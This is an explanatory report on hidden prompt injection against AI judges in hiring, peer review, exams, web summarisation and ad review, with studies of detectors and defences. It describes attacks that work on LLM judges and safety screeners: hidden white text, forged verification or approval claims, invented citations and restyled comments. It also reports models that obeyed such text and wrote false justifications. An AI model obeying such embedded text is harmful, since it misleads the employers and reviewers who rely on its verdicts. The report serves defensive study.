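NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, also hid instructions in its 2026 submissions. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes how this misled an honest reviewer. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, saw the hidden text when he converted a paper to another format, assumed its authors had put it there, and rejected the paper. He reversed the rejection after finding similar text in a second paper. Auer objects that the method treats reviewers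 as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, reports overwhelming support from researchers tired of reviews copied from a chatbot. The NeurIPS organisers told The Transmitter that they could not discuss the prompts in detail without making them less effective.

Mistakes like Auer's are a drawback of the method. Once organisers hide text in every paper, a reviewer who finds some can no longer assume that the authors put it there, and a reviewer who doesn't know about the trap may penalise authors for text the organisers added.

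### Exams and essays

Students could fool automated graders long before language models. In 2014 Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a group of students built a program that turned a few keywords into grammatical nonsense, and commercial essay-scoring software gave the results high marks. The software measured features such as vocabulary and sentence length, which usually accompany good writing but don't require meaning. A language model is much better at detecting nonsense, but it can also follow a request written in the essay, which the older software could not.

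In *Too Easily Fooled?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in exam files, but the models they tested were answering the questions, not marking them. The files contained one or two sums such as 1 + 2, and white text naming the answer to give. On the first multiple-choice question, GPT-4o gave whatever answer the white text named, even a letter that wasn't among the choices. DeepSeek-V3 ignored the white text but followed the same words in black. Its software may never have passed the white text to the model, in which case the result shows nothing about the model's judgment. Three reasoning models almost never followed the white text.

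This test is very small, and exam writers are not seeking a better mark. The earlier experiment on exam graders is closer to the problem. In that experiment, adding text to student answers raised the mark in 57% of attempts on average.

There is little evidence that students do this. Murray searched the web and found two theses with hidden prompts, and at least one of those prompts seemed intended to spoil a summary rather than improve a grade. But a web search would miss most cases, because submitted coursework is rarely public. Lin describes the opposite practice, in which teachers hide odd instructions in assignments to expose students who paste them into a chatbot, the same method ICML used on its reviewers.

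### Web pages and advertisements

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mostly from an October 2025 crawl, and two indexes of internet-connected machines. They confirmed 15,387 instructions to AI systems on 11,722 pages. In that crawl, about one page in 124,000 contained such instructions.

About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, such as code comments or technical information sent with the page. Site owners hid many of the rest with the same methods applicants use in résumés. Copying was common here too, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the instructions.

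Most of the instructions had a different purpose from Dana's. The largest group, 8,894 instructions, was meant to disrupt whatever system was reading the page, usually by making it produce rubbish. Thousands more were meant to stop AI companies from reusing the content or to identify automated visitors. Only 1,521, about a tenth, were meant to improve the reputation of a person, product or source, and 48 of those promoted a job candidate. Most of the instructions are part of a dispute between site owners and the companies that collect their pages, in which no one is being judged.

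The researchers tested 100 of these instructions on 13 models by asking each model to summarise the pages containing them, with each page presented in four ways. The models followed the hidden instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The highest rate for any group was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. Plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden, so the model has less evidence that the passage is suspect. This is a risk for résumé screeners, which often work from extracted text.

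The 8% doesn't measure how often a web page can improve a verdict, because the task was summarising. Many of the instructions asked for something absurd, which a model may be more likely to refuse than a request to judge a product favourably. Low rates for the raw web pages are also misleading, because some models gave no usable answer when the input was too long.

*Fooling AI Agents* describes a case much closer to judging. In December 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount. Hidden text on the page told an AI ad reviewer that a compliance team had already checked the ad and that it should be approved. Similar false claims about the rules worked well in the résumé experiments. However, Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such text getting past a working ad reviewer, so calling the page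 a "bypass" goes further than the evidence.

Product recommendations resemble hiring more closely, since a model chooses among competitors who each wrote their own description. Kumar and Lakkaraju showed in 2024 that text tuned by an algorithm could move a fictitious coffee machine to the top of a model's recommendations. The same year, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr got the AI search tools Bing and Perplexity to favour products whose pages contained text written to sway them. They also found that sellers face the same prisoner's dilemma as Dana and her rivals, which makes the recommendations worse. These models and search tools are now old, and neither study shows how many sellers do this.

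### Is hiring typical?

The four settings differ in what a successful manipulator gains and in what happens to one who is caught.

| | Hiring | Peer review | Exams | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | An interview | A publication | A mark | Traffic or sales |
| Repeat play | Many employers, often with the same file | The same few conferences every year | The same school for years | The page stays up for any system to read |
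| Can the judge trace the author? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| Penalty | Usually rejection, occasionally a ban | Rejection and a record of misconduct | The school's rules on cheating | Often none |

The reasoning that applied to Dana implies that researchers should be the most cautious, because they sign their papers, return to the same conferences, and depend on their reputations. An employer that catches Dana will usually tell nobody, but ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* says the conference keeps the names of people who break its rules and may give them to other conferences and journals that ask.

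The evidence doesn't show that this caution exists. But the papers found in 2025 came before the rulings, when many authors may not have considered hidden text misconduct, and the authors ICML caught that year kept their papers. Scammers fit the theory better, since they can abandon one website and open another. Of the web pages with hidden instructions that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained such instructions then, so site owners seem to face little pressure to remove them.

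The counts support a narrower conclusion, that people hide whatever they expect the judge to respond to. Applicants mostly hide keywords because screening software has looked for keywords for decades, while researchers hide requests in their papers because they imagine a reviewer pasting the file into a chatbot. Hiring is therefore unusual in how much of its hidden text is data injection, but not in how much people copy from one another, which also happened in papers and on web pages.

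The rates are not comparable, because every résumé in the hireEZ data was written to be judged, while most web pages were not, and nobody has a count for exams. Peer review is the best place to find out whether penalties work, because a conference keeps every paper as its reviewers saw it, including those that authors later clean up. ICML could run the same search on its submissions from before and after July 2025.

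## Can manipulation be detected?

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors of hidden text in résumés, and hireEZ now runs both in its products.

One rule-based detector checks how text looks on the page. It flags text that is smaller than about 4 points, is almost the same colour as its background, or leaves hardly any visible mark. It then sends only the flagged text to a language model (GPT-5 in the tests), which classifies each excerpt as attempted manipulation or an accident of layout.

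The page-comparison detector gives a model the page images and all the extracted text, and the model reports any text it can't find on the page. This can catch hiding methods that nobody has written a rule for, but the model has to read every résumé in full.

| | Rule-based | Page comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | 86.1% | 92.7% |
| Average time per résumé | 1.35 seconds | 24.82 seconds |
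| Cost per résumé | $0.0001 | $0.0134 |
| Cost for about 200,000 résumés | $20 | $2,680 |
| Typical false alarms | Decorative lettering, watermark fragments, unusual headers and footers | Visible text that the model wrongly reports as hidden |

The precision figures come from 62,029 résumés that both detectors processed. Both flagged 517 of them, and the researchers found hidden manipulation in all 100 of these that they checked by hand. The rule-based detector alone flagged another 276, and 60 of the 100 they checked contained manipulation. Page comparison alone flagged 85, of which 41 contained manipulation. The rule-based detector therefore found more manipulated résumés (about 683, compared with 558) but also wrongly flagged more résumés (about 110, compared with 44). The researchers left out a quarter of the original set, mostly because page comparison ran out of time on very long résumés.

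### Why a rare offence is hard to police

Zhang and colleagues also tested three general detectors of prompt injection on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which were manipulated. The numbers below for honest résumés flagged are calculated from the published rates.

| Detector | Manipulated résumés caught (of 100) | Honest résumés flagged (of 9,900) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7 | 5 | 58.3% |
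| PromptGuard | 5 | 6 | 45.5% |
| DataSentinel | 87 | about 9,600 | 0.9% |

DataSentinel flagged 87% of the manipulated résumés, but it also flagged nearly all the others. If 1% of résumés are manipulated, an employer who picked résumés at random would be right 1% of the time, slightly more often than DataSentinel.

PromptArmor and PromptGuard missed almost all of the 100 manipulated résumés because they are designed to find instructions, and most applicants who hide text hide keywords. If these résumés were typical of hireEZ's, only about ten contained instructions, and catching five or seven of those would be a respectable result.

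Even a much better detector can produce mostly false alarms when manipulation is rare. Suppose it catches 90% of manipulated résumés and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. In a million résumés, the results depend on how many are manipulated, which statisticians call the base rate:

| Share manipulated | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
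| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 1% |

Zhang and colleagues' rule-based detector reaches 86% precision at a base rate near 1% because it flags fewer than one honest résumé in 500. If manipulation were a tenth as common, the same detector's precision would fall to about 38%. A vendor's precision figure is therefore of little use to an employer whose applicants manipulate their résumés at a different rate from those in the vendor's test.

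### How many did both detectors miss?

A detector's recall, the share of manipulated résumés it catches, is harder to measure because someone has to find the ones it missed. Zhang and colleagues audited 100 unflagged résumés and found no manipulation. They took this as a sign that misses are rare but did not claim there were none.

The audit found no hidden text in 100 résumés that neither detector had flagged, but the true share p could still be as high as about 3%. At that share, the chance of finding none in 100, (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, is about 5%. Three per cent of the 61,151 unflagged résumés is about 1,800, twice as many as the 878 that at least one detector flagged. In that case, the two detectors together would have caught fewer than three in ten of the résumés with hidden text.

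The overlap between the detectors suggests a much smaller number. Page comparison caught 517 of the roughly 683 real cases that the rule-based detector found, or 76%. If the 558 real cases it found in total were also 76% of all real cases, there were about 737, and the two detectors together missed only 13. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. But this method assumes that the detectors miss cases independently. Both used GPT-5 and depended on the extracted text, so they probably miss some of the same cases, and 13 is likely too low.

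A larger audit would narrow the range between 13 and 1,800. If reviewers checked about 250 unflagged résumés and found no manipulation, they could conclude with the same confidence that the detectors caught at least half of the real cases. To conclude that the detectors caught 90%, reviewers would need to check about 2,300 résumés. The audit is slow because reviewers have to read whole résumés instead of flagged excerpts, but it is needed only occasionally.

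### A cheaper cascade

The job site Indeed receives millions of résumés a day, too many to send them all to a large model. Augey, Levy and Akdemir describe a two-stage system built at Indeed in *RAPIDS*, a paper from the industry track of the 2026 Association for Computational Linguistics conference. A small model reads the extracted text of every résumé and passes anything suspicious to a larger one. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' detectors, the system looks for text meant to manipulate a screener whether or not it is hidden.

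The researchers trained the small model on synthetic attacks, which another model had generated from 737 real examples and about 40 handwritten ones. Training cost a dollar or two and raised the model's recall on a synthetic test from 2% to 95%. They then lowered its threshold so that it caught 99%, which also increased false alarms. It sent 3.5% of real, honest résumés to GPT-5-mini for a second check. Checking took an average of 0.115 seconds per résumé and cost $13.70 per million, compared with 2.4 seconds and $389 when GPT-5-mini checked every résumé.

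On 1,945 real résumés, 168 of them manipulated, the system caught 165 and wrongly flagged 3 of the 1,777 honest ones. The researchers had deliberately included a far higher share of manipulated résumés than Indeed normally receives, which they put at about 0.01% or more. At 0.01%, a million résumés would include 100 manipulated ones. The system would flag 98 of those along with about 1,700 honest ones, so only about one flag in 18 would be correct.

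That estimate is based on only three false alarms, and the honest résumés in the test may have looked more suspicious than usual. But even if the false alarm rate were ten times lower in ordinary use, most flags would still be wrong.

The high recall may also overstate how well detection works. Indeed's monitoring system, which is based on a language model, had found the real attacks, so the test could not include any that the system had missed. The other tests have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues used 100 manipulated résumés that both of their own detectors had flagged, so their test cannot show which detector is better. Murray's PhantomLint, which reads the text in an image of the page and compares it with the extracted text, found all 113 real hidden prompts in its test. But Murray had collected many of them by searching the web for well-known phrases, and PhantomLint begins by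 looking for similar phrases. These tests show that software can find familiar kinds of manipulation, but they are much weaker evidence that it can find unfamiliar ones.

Most of the manipulation employers receive may be familiar, since applicants copy from one another. In Indeed's test, a list of 35 stock phrases caught 37% of the real attacks with no false alarms. Augey and colleagues found that the trained small model mostly missed short, plain requests. Even GPT-5-mini missed a three-word plea to be hired, though they note that the plea might be sincere. They recommend having the larger model check a random sample of the résumés that pass the first stage. This would reveal some of the small model's misses, but only a person could find attacks that both models overlook.

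### Lies and polish in plain view

If Dana falsely lists Python among her visible skills, neither of Zhang and colleagues' detectors will flag it, and neither will a detector that looks for instructions.

Barach found a related limit in a small test on 104 synthetic documents. The detector raised no false alarms but missed four injections, all in visible text. Barach calls this a dilemma for the attacker, who struggles to hide the text from a recruiter while also making it less conspicuous to software. The dilemma is real for commands, which look absurd on a page, but much weaker for invented skills, which look normal. Good detection of hidden text may therefore push some applicants to lie in visible text instead.

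Restyled text also contains nothing that these detectors look for, but an employer could try to detect the chatbot's style, as some schools and conferences do with commercial tools.

### When a detector increases the use of chatbots

Jagadeesan and colleagues studied how writers respond to such tools. In their model, a piece of writing has several measurable features, and the detector uses only one of them, z₁, which might be the number of stock chatbot phrases. It flags the writing if z₁ is above a threshold ν. Without help a writer would produce h, while the chatbot would produce ℓ, which has more of the detected feature. The writer gives the chatbot a share α of the work, and the resulting draft is

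m(α) = αℓ + (1 − α)h

The writer can then edit the draft into a final version z, and chooses α and z to maximise

U = Q(z) − β × 1[z₁ > ν] − γ(1 − α) − C(m(α), z)

Q is the quality of the final version, and β is the penalty for being flagged (the term in square brackets equals 1 if the detector flags the writing and 0 otherwise). γ is the extra effort of writing without the chatbot, and C is the effort of editing. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that the effort of editing always outweighs the improvement it brings, so nobody edits unless there is a detector to avoid.

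Their first theorem shows that a detector can make some people use a chatbot more. Suppose Dana's own cover letter would contain 4 stock phrases and a chatbot's would contain 10. Each phrase makes a letter worth $3 less to her, but the chatbot's letter is otherwise worth $12 more, counting the time it saves. Her own letter is therefore worth $6 more overall, so she writes it herself. The hospital then introduces a detector that flags any letter with more than 2 stock phrases, and flagged letters are severely penalized. Cutting the phrases to 2 would cost her $20 for her own letter and $26 for the chatbot's. The chatbot's letter is now worth $6 more after editing, so she switches to the chatbot.

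| | Her own letter | The chatbot's letter |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | −$12 | $12 − $30 = −$18 |
| With the detector, after editing | −$6 − $20 = −$26 | $12 − $6 − $26 = −$20 |

Without the detector, she writes the letter herself because the chatbot's clichés outweigh its advantages. With the detector, she has to remove clichés whether she or the chatbot drafts the letter, so the chatbot's main drawback disappears and she uses it. A harsher penalty doesn't change her choice, because the detector flags neither version once it's edited.

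The second theorem gives three conditions that must hold whenever a detector increases someone's use of the chatbot. The detected feature must lower quality, editing must be able to fool the detector, and the extra cost of editing the chatbot's draft must be less than the harm its extra clichés would have done. In the example, the extra cost is $6 and the harm is $18. Removing the six extra phrases alone would cost more than $18, so the third condition holds only if the cost per phrase falls as Dana removes more of them. That is plausible if she can have another program remove every stock phrase at once, and less plausible if she edits by hand.

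According to the third theorem, a detector can lower quality even when it penalises something bad. Suppose Dana can't edit out the chatbot's clichés, and the detector penalises any letter with more than half as many clichés as the chatbot would use. The chatbot's clearer explanations would add $20 to the quality of her letter and its clichés would subtract $10, so without a detector she would let it write the whole letter. To avoid the penalty, she writes half the letter herself. The clichés now subtract only $5, but the explanations add only $10, so the net improvement falls from $10 to $5. A detector that penalises polish can do harm more directly, by giving people a reason to add typing errors.

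The fourth theorem is that, for every writer in the model, the detected feature stays the same or rises when chatbots arrive, then stays the same or falls when a detector is introduced. A drop in stock phrases is therefore poor evidence that people have stopped using chatbots.

Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for this rise and fall in computer science abstracts on arXiv. They sampled 3,000 abstracts a month from 2013 to 2025 and picked the 100 words whose frequency had changed most in each of nine overlapping three-year windows. A language model sorted these into topic words and style words, such as "delve". In the window from 2022 to 2025, an average of 26.4 of the 100 were style words that had risen and then fallen, compared with at most 0.6 in any earlier window. Topic words showed no comparable jump.

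The timing fits the theory, but newer language models may simply use these words less, and the researchers do not claim that detection caused the fall. Their theorems prove that some writers would respond in these harmful ways while others would use chatbots less or write better, but they do not show how common the harmful responses are. The theory also assumes that everyone knows exactly where the threshold is, which few applicants do.

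### The cost of a false accusation

Automatically rejecting everyone whom the rule-based detector flagged would have turned away about 110 honest applicants, who would probably never have learned why.

The harm could also recur, because a watermark fragment stays in the file and every employer that uses the same detector may flag the same honest applicant. Augey and colleagues warn that systematic errors in a fully automated hiring system could reduce people's chances of employment. Such errors may also affect some groups more than others. Two of PhantomLint's three false alarms on conference papers arose because the software misread letters from outside the English alphabet. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite research in which detectors of machine-written text misclassified the work of people writing in a second language.

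Human review takes comparatively little time. At two minutes each, a recruiter could check all 793 flagged excerpts in about 26 hours. Requiring both detectors to agree would reduce false alarms further, but it would miss about 200 of the real cases. Flags would still need review, because 100 correct flags out of 100 are consistent with an error rate of up to 3%.

Zhang and colleagues' reviewers applied three tests that an employer could adopt. They confirmed that the flagged text was in the file, that a reader could not easily see it, and that its content suggested an attempt to manipulate a screener. Only the third test requires much judgment. Even when reviewers judge correctly, they can't tell from these tests who added the text, which may have come from a template or a recruiter.

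A fair process would show the applicant the excerpt of hidden text and let them explain it or send a clean file before anyone decides. The employer could meanwhile assess the visible résumé, so that an honest applicant doesn't miss the vacancy while waiting. This works because both sides can look at the hidden text. An applicant accused of using a chatbot has no comparable way to respond, because the evidence is usually a detector's score, and people can write stock phrases without a chatbot's help.

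## Can the judge be built to ignore instructions in what it reads?

A detector works only if it detects the manipulation. Operators can also try to build the judge so that even undetected manipulation has no effect. They can try this at five points in the system, depending on which parts they control.

| Defence | Who can apply it | Instruction injection | Data injection | Restyling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
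| Read only what is visible on the page | Whoever runs the extraction program | Removes hidden commands | Removes hidden facts | No effect |
| Extract facts into fixed fields | Whoever designs the screening software | Leaves commands little room | No effect, or makes it easier | Strips out much of the prose |
| Mark submitted text as untrusted | Whoever writes the prompt | Reduces it | No effect | No effect |
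| Train the model to rank instructions by source | Usually the model's developer | Reduces it | No effect | No effect |
| Use several judges | Anyone who can pay for the extra calls | Helps if the text fools only some of them | Little effect | May dilute one model's preferences |

The remaining way for a subject to raise its verdict is to improve, and none of the five defences should penalise that. In practice, a defence can make a judge harsher with everyone, as happened with both the warning and the extra training that Mu and colleagues tried.

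### What reaches the judge

If the screener receives only the text a recruiter would see, hidden text has no effect. A program like Zhang and colleagues' page-comparison detector could delete the hidden words before the judge reads anything. A false alarm would then usually delete a fragment of a watermark rather than lose the applicant an interview, but it could also delete a real qualification. Barach also recommends extracting only what the page displays, but his open-source defence, ResumeShield, does not yet do this for PDFs or word-processor files.

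The second defence limits what can pass from the résumé to the decision. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) applies two designs of this kind to a résumé-screening assistant. In the first design, called map-reduce, a separate model call reads each résumé and returns only short answers in a set format, which a later step combines. In the second design, one model reads the outside text but cannot act on it, and the model that directs the work never receives that text.

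With either design, the hospital's final step might receive "SQL: 4 years; Python: no" for Dana. Those fields can't hold a command, and her text can't interfere with the assessment of other applicants. But the model that fills in the fields still reads her résumé, so a command there could make it fill them in wrongly. Dana could also get a false entry without a command, by inventing a skill.

### Labels around the résumé

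An employer that rents a model can still control how the prompt presents the résumé. Roy and colleagues tested several ways to do this as part of a wider audit of screeners. They took 14 job descriptions from Indian sources in IT, law, healthcare operations, medicine and education. For each job, GPT-5.6 wrote a résumé that met every requirement, and the researchers made 14 variants by removing required qualifications or adding preferred ones, for a total of 210 résumés. Four openly available models judged them, with 20 calls per résumé.

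The first half of the audit compared six forms of verdict without any attacks: shortlist or reject, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés, and a ranking of four. Scores tracked qualifications best. After the researchers removed three required qualifications, every model's average score fell in at least 13 of the 14 jobs, while Nemotron-3-Ultra's shortlisting rate fell in only two. The accuracy of the checklists varied by model. MiniMax-M3 identified 26% of the missing requirements and DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified 87%, so the reliability of fixed fields depends on the model that fills them in.

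In comparisons, order mattered so much that Nemotron and DeepSeek picked the weaker of two résumés more than half the time when the stronger one came first. In rankings of four, the strongest résumé did best when it was listed last. Changing the surname on a résumé had no significant effect on average, although individual scores sometimes changed a lot. In a parallel test with names common among American ethnic groups, only Nemotron showed significant differences.

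The second half tested commands from two sources, using 56 of the résumés. One was an insider, such as a recruiter who tells the screener to waive a requirement but has no permission to waive it. With only the hiring rule in the prompt, the models complied 65% of the time. Stating what users were allowed to change cut compliance to 6%. Also marking the request, by replacing the spaces between its words with a special character, cut it to about 1%. The screener still has to obey an administrator who has permission, and three of the four models did so every time.

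The other source was the applicant. Roy and colleagues placed commands at the top, middle or end of the résumé. Some demanded a favourable verdict, some falsely claimed that a manager had approved an exception, and some asked the judge to accept weaker evidence. They presented each résumé in five ways: as plain text, with a warning that it was evidence, not instructions, or with that warning plus one of three additions (boundary markers, marked spaces, or an encoding that the model had to decode). They report that separating and labelling the inputs cut compliance from about 96% to below 6%.

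That result doesn't hold for every model. With a warning alone, no attacks on GPT-OSS-120B succeeded, and a warning with marked spaces greatly reduced successful attacks on MiniMax and DeepSeek. Nemotron kept following the attacks' instructions even with the marked spaces. A hospital that used the same prompt with Nemotron would lose much of the protection.

Roy and colleagues also checked the reasons the models gave in 2,191 cases where the original decision went against what the attacker wanted. The attack reversed 93 of these decisions, and every reversal came with a new fault in the justification, such as marking a missing qualification as met. This is expected, since an accurate account of the résumé wouldn't support the reversed decision. Of the 2,098 decisions that didn't change, eight (0.4%) also gained faulty reasons, so a correct rejection can still leave a false statement about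 an applicant's qualifications in the employer's records.

The résumés were synthetic, and the attacks were fixed in advance. Nobody revised them after seeing which ones failed.

### A perfect score from a simulated screener

ResumeShield appears to do better still. Of the 104 synthetic documents in Barach's test, 72 contained a command. The defence first removes undisplayed text, then cleans up disguised characters, then deletes phrases that look like instructions. Finally, it puts what remains inside a fence, a pair of markers, and the prompt says that nothing between them is an instruction. The attack success rates were:

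| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Deleting instruction-like phrases | 61.1% |
| Removing undisplayed text | 33.3% |
| All three filters | 16.7% |
| Fence alone | 0% |
| Filters and fence | 0% |

The "screener" in this test was a short program, not a language model. It awarded 100 points if it found a command outside the fence and never checked inside the fence. The 0% and the 100% therefore follow from the program's rules and would have been the same for any fenced or unfenced command it could recognise.

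Barach acknowledges this and says that a real model would sometimes obey fenced text, but he still expects the fence to beat the filters. That ranking depends on the same assumption. If a real model obeyed fenced commands 30% of the time, the fence alone would do worse than the three filters, and Nemotron's results make such a rate plausible.

The filter results are more informative because they show which documents still contained a recognisable command after cleaning. Removing undisplayed text left 24 successes, which matches the number of documents whose commands were visible or only disguised with unusual characters. The experiment doesn't show how much protection the fence gives, but the fence is still worth using because it adds only about 55 tokens to the prompt.

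### Ranking instructions by source

Developers have begun to train models to give different sources different authority. In OpenAI's published rules, the operator's system message outranks the user's message, and tool results, such as those from a web search, have no authority. An employer usually can't train a rented model this way, but it could use the existing training by presenting a résumé to the model as a tool result.

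Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, tried this on seven models and three judging tasks. Other language models searched for a text that would win a good verdict without answering the question, revising it over seven rounds against each layout. The researchers then tested the best texts on new questions. These are average success rates for five of the judges when grading school arithmetic:

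| Judge | Everything in one message | Answer as tool result | Warning, no tool | Tool result and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71% | 97% | 65% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48% | 53% | 34% | 15% |

The tool role has the least authority, but using it often made the attack easier. Gros and Gleave compared layouts with and without it 60 times across all tasks and models. Attacks succeeded clearly more often with it in 29 comparisons and clearly less often in one. Gros and Gleave suspect that models learn to trust tools because search results and calculations are usually right in training. Many of the successful texts claimed that the answer had already been verified, as a trustworthy tool might report.

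The warning stopped nearly all the attacks on GPT-5.4, but across the study it clearly helped in only 7 of 42 comparisons and did harm in 3. When the judge chose between two answers, most models resisted the attacks well in every layout, partly because the attacker did not know where its text would appear. More reasoning also helped. When the researchers replayed the tool-result attacks on GPT-5.4 mini at a medium reasoning setting, the attacks' success rate fell to 27%.

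The order of the labelled parts in a request can change a judge's verdicts. Liu (2026), in *Adversarial Cues in Decision Models Used as Judges*, studied Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that writes no text and only assigns probabilities to preset answers. Jev had to reject 200 answers that gave the right value but ended with a wrong one. When the software sorted the parts alphabetically, a one-character edit raised the number Jev accepted from 2 to 52. With the parts in their original order, Jev accepted none. It passed the basic accuracy checks in both orders, so an operator who tested only ordinary answers would have missed the weakness. GPT-6 Sol made no such errors in either order.

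### Several judges

A committee of judges can outvote a member that has been fooled. If an attack fools each of seven judges 20% of the time, independently of the others, it fools a majority only 3% of the time. If it fools each judge 60% of the time, however, it fools a majority 71% of the time, so the committee is easier to fool than a single judge.

The thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, from October 2026, tested committees of judges against an attack that repeatedly revised its text. The attack succeeded 73.8% of the time on Gemma-3-4B alone, 39.4% on a committee of three, 26.8% on five and 19.3% on seven. Gemma was the weakest judge in the study, so comparing the committees with it exaggerates their benefit. The attack succeeded 42.9% of the time on Claude 3 Opus alone, so the committee of three offered no clear advantage over a single better model.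 The committee of seven did, but it used about seven times the computation.

These gains can't come from independent voting, since the attack succeeded against most of the individual judges more than half the time. The thesis suggests that text tuned to one model works less well on others. This is plausible, but tuned text still worked on other open models 50% to 63% of the time, which is too often for a majority vote alone to explain 19.3%. The committees probably relied on a few members that were much more resistant to the attack. An attacker who could test text on the whole committee might do better. Preliminary tests suggested that committees drawn from one model family gain less.

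Different models make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculates that a nine-model panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent votes, and the panel did little or no better than its best member. *RoPoLL* (2026) uses a method of combining scores that tolerates corrupted judges, and with 30% corruption its three small models outperformed a single model with 18 times as many parameters. The method helps when only some judges fail. But Dana's text goes to every judge, and if it misleads most of them, the other judges' scores look like outliers.

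Judges should also vote before they see one another's opinions. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026) reports that judges readily accept an invented verdict presented as another panel member's. The panel should then discard any quoted opinion that contradicts the majority of the blind votes.

### Attackers who adjust

Defences often look strong in tests because researchers chose the attacks before seeing the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences for agents, one that marks which text to trust and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attacks fixed in advance succeeded as little as 1% of the time. A search that learned from its failures succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences, and human volunteers also found hundreds of successful attacks.

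Training narrows this gap but does not close it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences. On one small Qwen model, the strongest attack's average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% when the attacker could adapt. Some defences that had looked excellent, including a model trained to disregard injected commands, failed up to half the time.

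Both studies tested agents, and the second used small models. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used an adaptive search against current judges that screen requests and emails for danger. The search got 11 of 50 harmful requests past GPT-6 Astra and 5 of 50 past Jev, a difference that could be chance. It got 13 to 20 of 50 phishing emails past GPT-6 Astra and 6 or 7 of 50 past Jev.

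How much this matters depends on who or what is being judged. Dana gets almost no feedback, so the rates for fixed attacks describe her chances better. Applicants who share prompts online are together searching, very slowly, for ones that work, but they can't tell which prompts worked. These defences do worst against attackers like a policy in training, which gets a score for every answer.

### What would pass through a perfect barrier

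Plain commands already work poorly on the newest judges. In Li and colleagues' tests, a command to ignore the question got no harmful request past any of the six judges given it. False reports worked much better. When phishing emails included forged results of earlier security checks, GPT-6 Astra passed 33% of the emails it had previously flagged, Jev passed 29%, and three GLM models passed between 8% and 11%. On Jev, forged fields that stated a verdict on the email worked far better than fields that only claimed authority.

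*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found the same contrast. Its prompt told judges to disregard claims about grading, and they mostly did. Claude Haiku's accuracy even rose from 74.6% to 88.1% when a response contained a note addressed to the evaluator, apparently because the judge counted the note against the response. But invented citations changed about 30% of verdicts for every text-writing judge, including a Claude Opus model that reasoned before giving its verdict.

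A judge that ignores every instruction in what it reads can still be misled by false information, such as an invented citation. Suppose engineers perfectly separate the hospital's instructions from Dana's résumé, so that nothing in the résumé can alter the instructions. The verdict must still depend on the résumé, or the hospital would learn nothing from it. A command to pass her would then have no effect, but a false line about Python could still change the verdict. Most of the hidden text in the hireEZ data was data injection, which perfect separation would not have made less effective.

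Ignoring instructions also doesn't protect a judge from restyled text, because judges respond to argument as well as to facts. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) let an outside attacker attach as many as ten short comments to a case. A second model discarded any comment that added a fact, gave a command or claimed authority, so the remaining comments could only reinterpret what was already in the case. Those comments still reversed 34.7% of Jev's correct decisions, and between 47% and 67% of the correct decisions made by five similar models. The attacker could query the judge up to 100 times per case, far more often than any applicant could.

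Wang and colleagues defend against this by asking the judge again without the outside comments and keeping the decision it reaches from the trusted record, so the comments can't affect the final decision. This requires a record that the interested party didn't write, such as the original file in a customer complaint. The hospital has no such record of Dana unless it gets one from a former employer or an exam board, or runs its own test.

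## Can rules be designed so that gaming does not pay?

An employer may be unable to stop applicants from misleading its judge with their résumés, but it can change what they stand to gain by trying. Applicants benefit from manipulation when the expected gain is larger than the effort plus the expected penalty, and the employer's rules affect all three. Researchers have proved many results about such rules in simplified models and simulated some of the rules on real résumés and loan records, but they have tried very few on real applicants.

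### Rejection as a penalty

The simplest penalty is to reject any applicant whose manipulation the employer detects. Let b be the chance that an honest application succeeds, Δ the amount that manipulation adds if nobody notices it, and q the chance of detection. A manipulator succeeds only if the employer misses the manipulation, so ignoring a few minutes of effort, manipulation pays when

(1 − q)(b + Δ) > b, which is the same as q < Δ / (b + Δ)

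If manipulation would raise a weak applicant's chance of success from 10% to 40%, the applicant gains from it unless the employer detects at least 75% of cases. A strong applicant whose chance would rise from 50% to 60% stops gaining once the detection rate reaches 17%. Rejection alone therefore deters strong applicants first, because they have much more to lose, although the employer would prefer to deter weak applicants first.

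Barring manipulators from future vacancies lowers the detection rate needed to deter them. If an applicant's expected loss from a ban is K times the value of getting this job, the threshold falls to Δ / (b + Δ + K). Suppose the ban covers ten later vacancies, and the applicant has the same honest chance at each as at this one. K is then 1 for the weak applicant and 5 for the strong one, and their thresholds fall to 21% and 2%. But an applicant with an honest chance of 1%, which manipulation would raise to 31%, still gains unless the employer detects at least 73% of cases.

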